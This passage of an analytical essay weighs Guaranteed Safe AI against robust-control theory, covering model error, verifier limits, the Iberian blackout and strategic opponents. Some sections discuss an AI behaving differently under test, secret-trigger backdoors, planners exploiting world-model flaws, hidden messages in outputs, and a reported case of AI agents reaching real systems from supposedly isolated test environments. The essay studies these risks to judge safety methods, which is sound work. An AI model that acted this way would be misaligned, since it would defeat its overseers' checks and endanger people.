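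The number of readings needed also depends on how error is measured. Dahleh and colleagues add up the errors over the whole response, whereas the small-gain test uses peak gain. *Complexity of identification of linear systems with rational transfer functions* (Harrison, Partington and Ward, 1998) compares these measures under worst-case noise, for a class of linear systems with prior limits on their dynamics. The summed error requires exponentially many readings, but for peak gain the number grows only with the square of the model's degree. An engineer who wants a small-gain proof may therefore not need exponentially many readings.

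Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that even with random noise, some classes of linear systems take exponentially many samples to learn, whatever method the engineer uses. The difficulty arises when inputs and noise reach some states only indirectly, through weak links. For example, if each state in a chain passes a tenth of its movement to the next, the tenth state receives about a billionth of a push on the first. If the tenth state also has noise of its own, finding that effect by averaging would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Tsiamis and Pappas show that the number of samples needed depends on how many steps an input takes to reach every state, so a system with a thousand states that the engineer can push directly may be easier to learn than a chain of thirty.

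The covering argument is therefore a weak objection where we know the form of the equations from physics. It is much stronger for a system such as an economy, where nobody knows the form. It is also harder to defend the assumption that the noise is independent in such a system, because errors often come from causes the model leaves out. If those causes persist, more data will not average out the errors.

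### Errors that build up over time

Small errors in a model's prediction of each step can add up to a large error by the fiftieth. Suppose that at every step the model adds an error of 0.01 and the system multiplies the existing error by a factor L.

| L | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | just under 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

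With L = 1.1, keeping the error below 0.1 for 50 steps would require a model about 116 times as accurate as the original. If feedback lowers L to 0.9, the original model keeps the error below 0.1 for as long as the system runs.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of variables. Suppose each machine in a system halves its own error at every step and picks up at most 0.4 times the largest error among the others. Whether there are a thousand machines or a million, the largest error shrinks to at most 0.9 of its previous value before the model adds its 0.01, so it never exceeds 0.1.

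Even a system with three variables can fail if its designer ignores the model's error. In the slides *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, Matni gives the example of three servers whose temperature deviations grow by 1% a step and also leak to their neighbours. Together the deviations can grow by about 2.4% a step. The designer has to learn these dynamics from experiments while limiting spending on cooling. When the designer treated the fitted model as exact, the servers melted about 10% of the time. Dean and colleagues report that such designs can fail even with abundant data, and that designs which allowed for the estimated error could stabilise systems where designs that ignored it failed.

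Someone still has to show that errors shrink. Dean and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for assuming that the controlled system contracts, an assumption they call "nearly impossible to verify in practice". In the scalar example, contraction depended on the error bound, because *a* had to lie in the assumed range and the actuator had to respond promptly.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat accumulating error as a growing chance that the model has been wrong at some step. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 95% over 50 steps and 61% over 500. The formula counts every model error as a possible disaster, so it does not account for feedback that would correct one.

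### Errors that connect separate channels

Two uncertainty sets can allow errors of the same size and still differ enormously in what they allow a proof to show. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, demonstrates this with a system that has two channels, like an espresso machine with separate loops for temperature and pressure. Write the known loop as a matrix whose rows give the signals coming out of channels 1 and 2:

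| | From channel 1 | From channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To channel 1 | 0.5 | 250 |
| To channel 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each channel returns its own signal at half strength. A signal in channel 2 also reaches channel 1 at 250 times its original strength, but nothing travels from channel 1 to channel 2. If T is the matrix of these gains, Δ is the error and I is the identity matrix, the loop becomes unstable once Δ is large enough that I + ΔT has no inverse.

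| Permitted error | Smallest error that breaks the loop |
|---|---|
| The same gain error in both channels | 2 |
| A separate gain error in each channel | 2 |
| A leak from channel 2 into channel 1 only | None |
| A leak from channel 1 into channel 2 only | 0.004 |
| Any error, including leaks in both directions | About 0.004 |

The leak from channel 1 into channel 2 is dangerous because it creates a feedback path. A signal grows by a factor of 250 on its way from channel 2 to channel 1, and a leak of 0.004 returns it to channel 2 at its original size. If the leak has the wrong sign, that is enough to make the loop unstable.

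An engineer who knows each channel's gain to within 10% is therefore very safe, since 0.1 is far below 2. But suppose that, to be cautious, the engineer allows any error of size up to 0.1, including leaks. The new set still contains the real system, but it also contains leaks 25 times as large as the one that breaks the loop, so the proof fails. Enlarging the set has made the guarantee vacuous, even though the machine and the controller are the same.

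The proof still holds if we keep the structure, but the structure is another prior assumption about the system. Here, it assumes that any leak from channel 1 into channel 2 is well below 0.004. Measuring each channel on its own can't reveal that leak, so the engineer has to test for it directly or have a physical reason to rule it out, such as insulation.

The number of such claims grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so a thousand channels have 999,000 possible one-way links between them. This is much slower than exponential growth, and in an engineered system one barrier can rule out thousands of links. A world model of people and institutions has few such barriers. The count also omits any channels the modeller did not think to include.

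Probabilistic arguments rely on structure in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard safety calculation for redundant components, such as two sensors on a self-driving car. If each sensor fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together at most one time in a million. Without independence, the bound is only one in a thousand, because one fault might disable both sensors.

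Engineers can use Doyle's structured singular value to calculate the tolerance for whatever error structure they specify. It is one divided by the size of the smallest permitted error that breaks the loop, so in Recht's example it is 0.5 for gain errors and about 250 for arbitrary errors. Lall (2001), in *Engr210a Lecture 19*, notes that computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

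Engineers can instead compute an upper bound by changing units. If they measure channel 2 in units a million times smaller, the 250 in the matrix becomes 0.00025. A 10% gain error is still 10% in the new units, so the ordinary small-gain test gives a tolerance of almost exactly 2. Changing units does not help with the set that allows leaks, because a leak's size changes with the units.

### How large a system verifiers can handle

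Even with a well-shaped set, a verifier has to finish its calculation. Annual competitions show roughly what current tools can do. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. A typical problem asks whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one.

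Some of the networks are large. One set of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and at least four of the tools entered it. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. One team added a method that handles larger networks and inputs better, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

The systems are much smaller when the network controls a machine. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition in which four tools tried to prove properties of such loops, using reachability analysis. This method computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. These are some of the benchmarks:

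| Benchmark | Variables describing the machine | Neural controller | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car that brakes | 6 | Five layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | In two versions, three hidden layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds for those versions |
| Simple steered vehicle | 4 | One layer of 500 neurons | 10 seconds |

Sasaki and colleagues say that these approaches do not yet work on the very large networks used in many real applications. They also call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

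Part of the gap between the competitions comes from accumulated error. The image problem involves a single pass through the network. In the car benchmark, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a proof covering five seconds must track the set of possible states through 50 rounds of control. At each round, the tool encloses that set in a shape it can compute with, and any unreachable states the shape includes carry over to the next round. If the dynamics expand the set, this excess grows as the error did in the row with L = 1.1, and the tool may fail to prove that a safe car is safe.

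These figures don't limit every proof. The argument about the thousand machines took a few lines because it required tracking only the largest of their errors.

### When a large system behaves simply

Proponents of GS AI can reply that the properties that matter in a large system can often be predicted from a few variables. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can predict its pressure from its temperature and density. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building world models in layers, the way scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They add that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate.

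A guarantee also requires the simple description to be a sound abstraction. In the example of the thousand machines, the engineer has to show that every machine halves its own error and picks up no more than 0.4 times the largest error elsewhere. That takes a thousand separate checks, which is feasible and far fewer than checking every combination of a thousand variables with ten values each. But each check has to hold in every condition the machine might operate under, and a single machine with a stronger link to its neighbours could invalidate the proof.

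Simple behaviour on average is weaker evidence, because it can depend on the parts acting independently. Suppose a million electric-car owners each have a 10% chance of charging at six o'clock. If their choices are independent, the number charging will almost always be between 99,000 and 101,000. If they all respond to the same cheap tariff, the number could be anywhere from zero to a million. A model that allows the whole range is sound, but a grid operator may be unable to prove anything useful with it.

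Proving an abstraction sound also requires a more detailed description to compare it with. For a gas or a motor, physics provides one that engineers trust. Nobody has an equally trusted description of the traders in a market, so modellers can test a simple market model against data but have nothing to derive it from. The reply therefore works best for large physical systems, and for engineered ones whose designers know how the parts connect.

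## Whether a bound can hold in an open environment

In an open environment, nobody can list every variable in advance. Relevant variables can appear that the model does not contain, and the system's own actions change the conditions it meets later. On a city street, for example, roadworks and new kinds of vehicle appear, and other drivers adapt to a self-driving car. A system of a thousand machines is large but not open, because its engineer can list every variable before switching it on.

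Widening the range of a variable already in the model does not account for a missing variable, as the late actuator showed. Suppose someone installs a second machine that pushes on the one in the worked example. When the first machine is at x = 0 with no correction, the equation x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) predicts that it will stay there whatever a is. Any push from the second machine therefore falls outside the uncertainty set, even if the engineer allows every possible value of a.

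The engineer can do better by adding a disturbance of limited size without specifying its cause. The earlier contract between two coupled machines relied on the pushes being at most 0.6, and the same limit works if the pushes come from a gust of wind or a passing lorry. So a bound can hold in an open environment if someone can limit the combined effect of everything the model leaves out.

This is harder when the missing part reacts to the machine. Suppose a = 1.5 and the neighbour pushes the first machine further from zero, with a force of 0.7 times its deviation. The deviation then grows by 10% a step. If the deviation starts at 0.1, the pushes stay below 0.6 for more than twenty steps, so the engineer's records would support the limit until shortly before the limit failed.

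### The Iberian blackout

Grid operators plan around an explicit set of failures. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must survive the loss of any single element, such as one line or one generator. Operators' calculations showed that the Iberian grid met this rule on the morning of 28 April 2025, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, but the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 that day.

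*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, reports that generators supplying 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Four seconds later, the Iberian Peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. The three generation losses together equalled only about 8% of the load that Spain lost in the blackout.

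The cause was high voltage. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. When some of them disconnected, the voltage rose and caused others to disconnect. Automatic defence plans responded by cutting off customers. This helps when a grid has too little generation, but it could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage.

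A made-up grid shows how a check of single failures can miss such a cascade. Suppose the voltage is 432 kV, each disconnection raises it by 2 kV, and every generator is supposed to stay connected up to 435 kV. Losing any one generator raises the voltage to 434 kV, so the grid passes the check. But if one of the remaining generators is actually set to disconnect at 433 kV, it disconnects too, the voltage reaches 436 kV, and the rest follow. The check was correct for the model, but the model had the wrong setting for one generator.

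In Spain, many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. There was also little room for error, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Digital Substation adds that local network operators had no real-time view of solar installations below 1 MW, which disconnected in large numbers. The output of these installations was close to a missing variable, at least for the people controlling the grid.

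The operators' own actions also changed the conditions they faced. Earlier that day they had damped oscillations in the grid using a procedure agreed between France and Spain, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. Operators also had to disconnect shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not manually switch on the rest in time.

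Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the circumstances of the Iberian blackout together "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", though it had an obvious interest in this conclusion. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigating panel found many interacting causes and considered the event the first of its kind. But *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, argues that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable generators and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

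UKERC's point limits what we can learn from the blackout about open environments. Engineers understood the physics of voltage, and the remedies the panel recommends already exist. N-1 is also a planning rule, not a robust-control proof that covers a whole set of dynamics. The blackout is good evidence that familiar parts can combine to make an engineered system fail in ways its operators hadn't planned for, but weaker evidence about variables that nobody knows of.

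### Unfamiliar hazards in learned world models

Engineers could at least have written down equations for the Iberian grid. For a robot that pulls a block out of a tower using camera images, designers often train a neural network on recordings to model the tower instead. The recordings cannot include every way the tower might fall.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, studies safety filters built on such models. These filters use the learned model to check a proposed action and to choose the fallback, so a mistake in the model affects both.

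A simulated car that has to avoid two hazards illustrates the problem. For one of the hazards, the training recordings had no examples of the car entering it. The model predicted that driving into that hazard would make the car jump to a safe position elsewhere, so a filter relying on the model could approve the move.

They address this by training several more predictors on the same recordings, each starting from different random settings. When the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure to avoid, even if the model classifies it as safe. The researchers set the threshold using recordings held out of training.

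They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They trained the model on 3,000 recorded attempts and ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter without the remedy | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
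| Learned filter with the remedy | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Variant that did not separate lack of knowledge from random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The remedy cut failures by a third compared with the plain learned filter, and the arm succeeded slightly more often, but it still failed in one attempt out of five. The more cautious variant in the last row reduced failures only a little further and left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. The remedy also reduced the failure rate on a real arm playing Jenga, when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse.

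Seo and colleagues say that their filter does not formally guarantee zero failures. Their statistical guarantee limits how often the filter will mistake familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. A safety proof needs a limit on the opposite mistake, which their calibration cannot supply because it uses only familiar examples. In a test with the simulated car, where they knew which states were unsafe, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of them. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

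Predictors trained on the same recordings can also agree and all be wrong. If ten models of the worked example were fitted to data recorded with the controller off, they would agree almost perfectly, but none would include the delay. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. The second assumption is the most doubtful in an open environment.

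### Physical law as an outer limit

Nothing in the Iberian blackout violated the laws of physics, and a proponent of GS AI could argue that those laws limit what a model has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues write that our best physical theories are probably completely accurate in certain domains. For example, the effects of quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. A model that allowed everything physics allows in such a domain would include everything that could happen there.

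Physical law can give a useful bound when something limits what enters the system. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres of water and its heater is on a circuit that cannot deliver more than 3 kilowatts. By conservation of energy, the heater can't warm the water by more than about 0.43 degrees a minute. This holds whatever the heater's software does, so an engineer doesn't need to list the possible software faults. But the water stays within that limit only if nothing else heats it, and conservation of energy doesn't rule out a fire next to the tank.

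The physical limits are far too loose to rule out many harms. A milligram of sugar and a milligram of botulinum toxin obey the same conservation laws, but only the sugar is safe to eat. The difference depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues propose inferring such facts from observations and treating the remaining uncertainty conservatively, but someone again has to justify how much uncertainty remains.

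Whether an environment is open depends partly on how we describe it. If we describe a street as particles and fields, a new kind of vehicle is just another arrangement of them and adds no new variable. But the number of possible arrangements is enormous, and a great many lead to a collision. If we describe the street as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, the set of possibilities is small enough to work with, but something outside those categories can appear. For a guarantee based on this simpler description to hold, we have to allow for everything the omitted details could do to the cars and pedestrians. Unless a barrier or something else gives us reason to exclude most of those effects, the guarantee becomes vacuous.

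### When the AI system changes its surroundings

Dalrymple and colleagues write that developers should assume "distributional shift", meaning that conditions in use will differ from those in the data, because powerful AI will itself create situations with no precedent. They therefore argue for using an explicit world model rather than relying on tests alone.

The argument is partly convincing. Suppose records show that a side street is never congested, and a navigation system starts sending drivers down it. With 20 extra cars an hour, the records still predict traffic well, but with 2,000 the street jams. A tester could not have predicted the jam from the old travel times alone, but could have with a model that included the street's capacity, even though nobody had ever seen the street full.

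Zou explains the difference in terms of causes. A system can learn from data that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety case also needs to establish how worse visibility affects safety. The correlation can differ from the causal effect if, say, human drivers slow down in fog. A model trained on their records might learn that fog adds little danger, which would be false for a car that didn't slow down.

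But a causal model extrapolates correctly only if it contains the relevant causes. If residents respond to the traffic by persuading the council to close the street, a model of capacity will not predict the closure. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations, so the problem also affects world models learned from data. Their formula for accumulated model error assumes a known upper limit on the model's chance of being wrong at each step. If the AI system keeps changing its surroundings, someone has to justify that limit for conditions that do not yet exist.

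### Staying where the model holds

A guarantee can require that the system stay where its model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for models based on physics. The proof would have to show both that the system meets its specification and that it never leaves the domains where the physical theories are known to hold.

The proof can use the model to show that the system stays where the model applies, without being circular, if the system starts inside that region. Suppose the engineer trusts the equation of the worked example only for deviations up to 6. With u = −1.1x, the next deviation is at most 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is still inside the region, so the equation also applies to the following step and to every later step while the machine runs.

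The proof depends on the edge of the region being a value of x, which is a variable in the model. If the equation also fails below freezing because the machine's lubricant thickens, no proof about x can show that the room will stay above freezing. The engineer needs a thermometer, and has to know beforehand that temperature matters. A runtime monitor can sometimes detect the mismatch between the model and the machine even when the cause is unknown, but only after the machine has begun to behave differently.

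Detection also has to leave enough time to act. In Spain, the first significant voltage variations appeared at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and the operators took several measures in that time. But the final cascade, from the first large disconnection to the full blackout, lasted about half a minute, which was too short for manual switching.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a backup system that has to meet only a smaller core specification once the car is outside its planned scenarios. The backup would have its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, because a car that only has to pull over safely needs to know less about traffic than one crossing a city. The approach is promising where a simple safe state exists. The equivalent is less clear for an AI system that has already given advice to thousands of people, since stopping the system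 would not undo what they do with the advice.

### Robust control for living systems

Medical devices have to work inside bodies that engineers did not design and cannot fully describe. *Multicellular Control* (Sarma, 2023), a thesis co-supervised by John Doyle, tries to extend robust control to living systems. Sarma writes that technologies for medicine and ecology face far more uncertainty and unmodelled dynamics than the theory has historically handled. Sarma proposes building on the fact that many living systems are themselves control systems and consist of many cells.

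One of Sarma's case studies concerns viral infections. Biologists have good equations for how a virus multiplies within a host, but know much less about how the body senses the virus and coordinates its response. Sarma treats the whole immune response as an unknown controller and calculates the best that any controller could do. This gives lower limits on how severe and how transmissible an infection will be that hold however the body carries out its response.

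The calculation shows that a useful bound can hold even when we know very little about part of a system. But a safety guarantee has to limit how badly things can go, and this bound only limits how well they can go. The calculation doesn't rule out a real immune response that is much worse than the best possible one.

Sarma also tested the general approach in the laboratory. A model of how cancers form predicted, surprisingly, that moon jellyfish would be protected from abnormal growths while regenerating tissue, and experiments confirmed it. The work progressed by finding structure that living things share and then testing its consequences on animals in a tank. A similar argument about an economy would require showing that its institutions dependably correct disturbances. Those institutions consist of people, who may deliberately change their behaviour once they know how the AI system works.

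## Whether strategic actors break the uncertainty set

Unlike a motor, a person who learns how an AI system works may try to defeat it. But robust control's proofs already cover the worst system in the uncertainty set, so an opponent who can do only what the set allows cannot break the guarantee, however clever or hostile.

### The worst case as an opponent

A robust design problem can be written as a game. The engineer chooses a controller K. An opponent who has seen K then chooses an error Δ from the uncertainty set U, and J measures how badly the system performs. The engineer looks for the controller that achieves

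min over K of [ max over Δ in U of J(K, Δ) ]

In the worked example, the engineer first chooses k for the controller u = −k·x, and the opponent then chooses a between 0.9 and 1.5. The engineer wants to minimize the fraction of the deviation left after one step, |a − k|, and the opponent wants to maximize it. If the engineer chooses k = 1.1, the opponent picks a = 1.5 and leaves 0.4. The engineer's best choice is k = 1.2, which leaves at most 0.3. If the engineer saw a before choosing k, they could set k = a and leave no deviation.

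Both earlier proofs still hold even if the opponent watches the machine and changes the value of a at every step, or times pushes of up to 0.6 to do the most damage. Neither proof depends on the changes or pushes being accidental.

### Opponents who look outside the set

An attacker has no reason to stay inside the uncertainty set, and gains most from a move the engineer left out. Suppose the controller in the worked example sends its corrections over a network that delivers one in a million messages a step late. A single late correction does little harm, so the engineer might reasonably leave delays out of the model. But an attacker who can delay messages will delay all of them, which makes the machine unstable, like the one with the late actuator. The engineer's records of accidental delays were accurate, but they gave no information about how often an attacker would cause one.

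Go shows how an opponent that searches for weaknesses differs from an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. The underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

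The rules of Go specify every legal move, so the attack did not exploit a gap in the world model. A proof covering every sequence of legal moves would have covered the attack too, but the game is far too large for anyone to produce one. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not predict its results against one that was looking for its weaknesses. An error bound estimated from ordinary behaviour could fail in the same way. The result therefore supports the GS AI argument against relying on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

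Their answer is to put the attacker in the world model. In their example of an AI system that translates computer code, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. This works well if something enforces the limits on the attacker, or if the list of possible moves is complete by construction, as it is for strings of bits sent to a program. Otherwise the threat model is an error bound that an intelligent opponent is trying to violate.

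An opponent can also behave well until the tests are over. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is hard to rule out by testing that an AI system recognises features unique to the test environment and behaves differently there. In the extreme case, somebody could plant a fault that appears only when the system receives a secret trigger. If the trigger is a particular 64-bit string, trying every string at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

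GS AI has a partial defence, because the verifier can check each output of the AI system instead of relying on how it behaved in tests. But this defence covers only the system being verified. The world model may also have to describe other people's AI systems, and a developer who estimates their behaviour from observation faces the same problem.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

The AI system being verified can also find the model's mistakes, even if it has no hostile aim. Suppose a planner chooses k for the controller u = −k·x by picking the value that makes the deviation shrink fastest in its model. The model has a = 1.2 and no delay, but the real actuator acts one step late.

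| k | Deviation left after each step, in the model | Long-run factor per step on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.10 |

The planner chooses 1.2, which is unstable on the real machine. The value that works best in reality, 0.36, is the worst of the five in the model. Searching for the best predicted result was certain to fail, while picking k at random from all the values that are stable in the model, between 0.2 and 2.2, would have had a 40% chance of finding one that also works on the real machine.

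A search can find the model's errors even when they occur independently across plans. Suppose each candidate plan has a 1% chance, independent of the others, of looking good only because the model is wrong about it. The chance that a search over N plans includes at least one such plan is 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting at least one misjudged plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
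| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

How often a planner chooses a misjudged plan depends on how many good plans there are and how good the misjudged ones look. Among 1,000 plans, about ten will look good by mistake. If another 20 really are good and the planner picks at random from all 30, it picks a bad one a third of the time. On a harder task where only one plan in the thousand really works, it picks a bad one about 91% of the time. If the errors make bad plans look better than any plan that really works, the planner will choose a bad one whenever it finds one.

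Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, use the term "model exploitation" when a policy learns to take advantage of a flaw in its simulator. For example, a planner searching for escape routes in Seo and colleagues' learned model of a car could have chosen a route towards the hazard because the model wrongly represented it as a way to safety.

A barrier in the model can be wrong in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that manages a data centre, using a world model that includes the isolation of each customer's programs from the others. If the model assumes this isolation, an action that would break it has no harmful effect in the model, so the verifier has no grounds to reject it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,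 described AI agents that had reached real systems during testing from environments assumed to be isolated.

### Bounds that hold for every plan

A search cannot exploit a model whose error is bounded for every plan. Suppose a specification requires the deviation to stay below 1, and the model's prediction of the largest deviation is never wrong by more than 0.1, whichever plan the AI system proposes. A verifier that approves only plans with a predicted deviation below 0.9 will then never approve an unsafe one. This holds however many plans the AI system searches and whatever its motive, because the bound covers every plan it could propose.

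An average error of 0.1 gives no such protection, because it describes a plan drawn at random, and planners don't choose at random. The model might be exactly right about 99 plans and wrong by 10 about the hundredth. If it predicts a deviation of 0.5 for that plan and the real figure is 10.5, a planner that ranks that plan best will choose it every time.

Bounds that hold for each plan with some probability fall between these two cases. If the model misjudges any given plan with probability at most p, the chance that it misjudges at least one of N plans is at most N·p, even if the mistakes are related. To keep this limit at 5%, p can be at most one in 20,000 for 1,000 plans, and one in 20 billion for a billion plans. Similarly, the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues use for accumulated model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, needs an ε that holds for the policy the AI system proposes, not an average over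 policies.

Control engineers' bounds are often of the stronger kind. The claim that a lies within 0.3 of 1.2 is about the machine itself, so it stays true whichever controller the engineer chooses. But the engineers at the sugar mill in effect knew their model's accuracy only under the old controller, and the model misled them as soon as they designed a faster one. Their search for a better controller was tiny compared with an AI planner's search.

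The verifier's calculation also has to cover every plan. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to accept some methods that search for the most harmful way each unknown could turn out, but are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. Dalrymple's original programme thesis describes these alongside stricter methods that give sound bounds. If such a search is stopped after an hour, it might give the wrong answer for 1% of harmful plans, and the arithmetic in the table would apply again. An AI system that proposes enough plans would eventually get a harmful one approved. A sound bound does not have this weakness, provided the world model is right.

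One way to limit the problem is to give the AI system fewer options. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. The paper proposes this mainly to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its outputs, but it also prevents the system from searching through approved plans for ones the model is wrong about.

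However, a unique solution can still be wrong. If the specification for the worked example requires k to remove the whole deviation in one step, the model without a delay has exactly one solution, k = 1.2, which fails on the late machine. Ammann also offers a weaker version, which limits how much information the AI system's choice can carry. For example, developers could draw four plans at random from those the verifier approves and let the AI system choose among them. If 1% of approved plans are bad, the chance that the four include a bad one is about 4%. But the best of four random plans may be much less useful than the best of a thousand.

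### Allowing for everything people might do

Allowing for every surprising thing people might do means lengthening the nondeterministic list of each person's possible actions. If the list is long enough, there may be no plan that works against all of them.

Suppose a self-driving car must never collide with a pedestrian, and pedestrians may be standing anywhere along a kerb 2 metres from its path. A pedestrian who can run at 5 metres per second can be in front of the car in 0.4 seconds. Even if the car starts braking the moment the pedestrian moves, and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it is sure to stop in time only if it was travelling at 3.2 metres per second (about 11.5 km/h) or less. If the kerb is half a metre away, the limit is 0.8 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace. If the uncertainty set also includes a pedestrian who runs into the side of a parked car,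 no plan, including leaving the car parked, meets the specification.

The developer can shorten the list of behaviors the guarantee must cover by assuming that pedestrians don't run in front of cars. This assumption is nearly always true, and it makes it possible to prove that ordinary driving is safe. It also lets anyone who wants to stop the car or discredit its maker do so by behaving in a way the list leaves out. A longer list protects against more opponents but permits fewer plans. An engineer can usually find a range for a motor that is wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, but there may be no such range for people.

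Ammann concedes much of this. In the same post, she says that GS AI is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out over large numbers of people, and that it isn't a promising approach to safe chatbots. She also says GS AI is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology for such a system, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't give a method. The proposal can work without such a method if the AI system has no direct contact with people, but then the system can't do jobs that require it.

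A world model can also treat people as partners instead of opponents. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which describes a person and an AI system as two players with the same goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the AI system does well by learning it from what the person does. This excludes many hostile or pointless actions from the model. But it requires an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many methods for learning goals from behaviour are highly sensitive to such assumptions.

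### Judging harm against doing nothing

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Dalrymple says his approach is most likely to fail because the guarantee is too restrictive and the AI system does nothing. To address this, his original programme thesis for ARIA proposes a specification that limits the probability that the AI system harms someone, but counts only those ways the unknowns could turn out in which the person "would not have been harmed if the AI did nothing". Ammann keeps a comparison with the AI system doing nothing in the revised thesis of May 2026.

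The comparison removes some absurd results. A pedestrian who trips on the kerb and breaks a wrist would have done so with or without the car, so the accident no longer counts against any plan. But hitting a pedestrian who runs in front of the moving car does count, since the road would have been empty if the car had stayed parked. Leaving the car parked now always meets the specification, because it is the baseline, but it may be the only plan that passes.

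It is less obvious how to apply the baseline when people react to the AI system. Suppose an assistant can stay silent or send message A or message B to someone who will then take either a safe or a dangerous dose of a medicine. To compare these cases, we have to hold fixed a rule that gives the person's response to silence, to A and to B. If we held the person's action fixed instead, no message could change the dose, and advice would be harmless by definition. With two possible doses and three situations, there are eight possible rules.

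Under four of the eight rules, silence leads to a safe dose, so only these four count under the baseline. Messages A and B each lead to a dangerous dose under two of those four. If the model allows all eight rules, the assistant can never send a message, however sensible. To permit a useful message, the developer has to exclude the rules under which people respond to it dangerously, or show that few people follow them. Either step relies on a claim about human behaviour, which needs evidence just as the error bound on a motor does.

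That evidence is hard to get, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the AI system's help. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some cases, so a definition has to consider what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 10% of people come to harm with the assistant and 10% without it. The same people might be hurt either way, in which case the assistant harmed nobody. Or it might have protected one 10% of people while hurting a different 10%. The results fit both cases and anything in between. A larger trial would make the two percentages more accurate, but only a model of how individual people respond could narrow the range.

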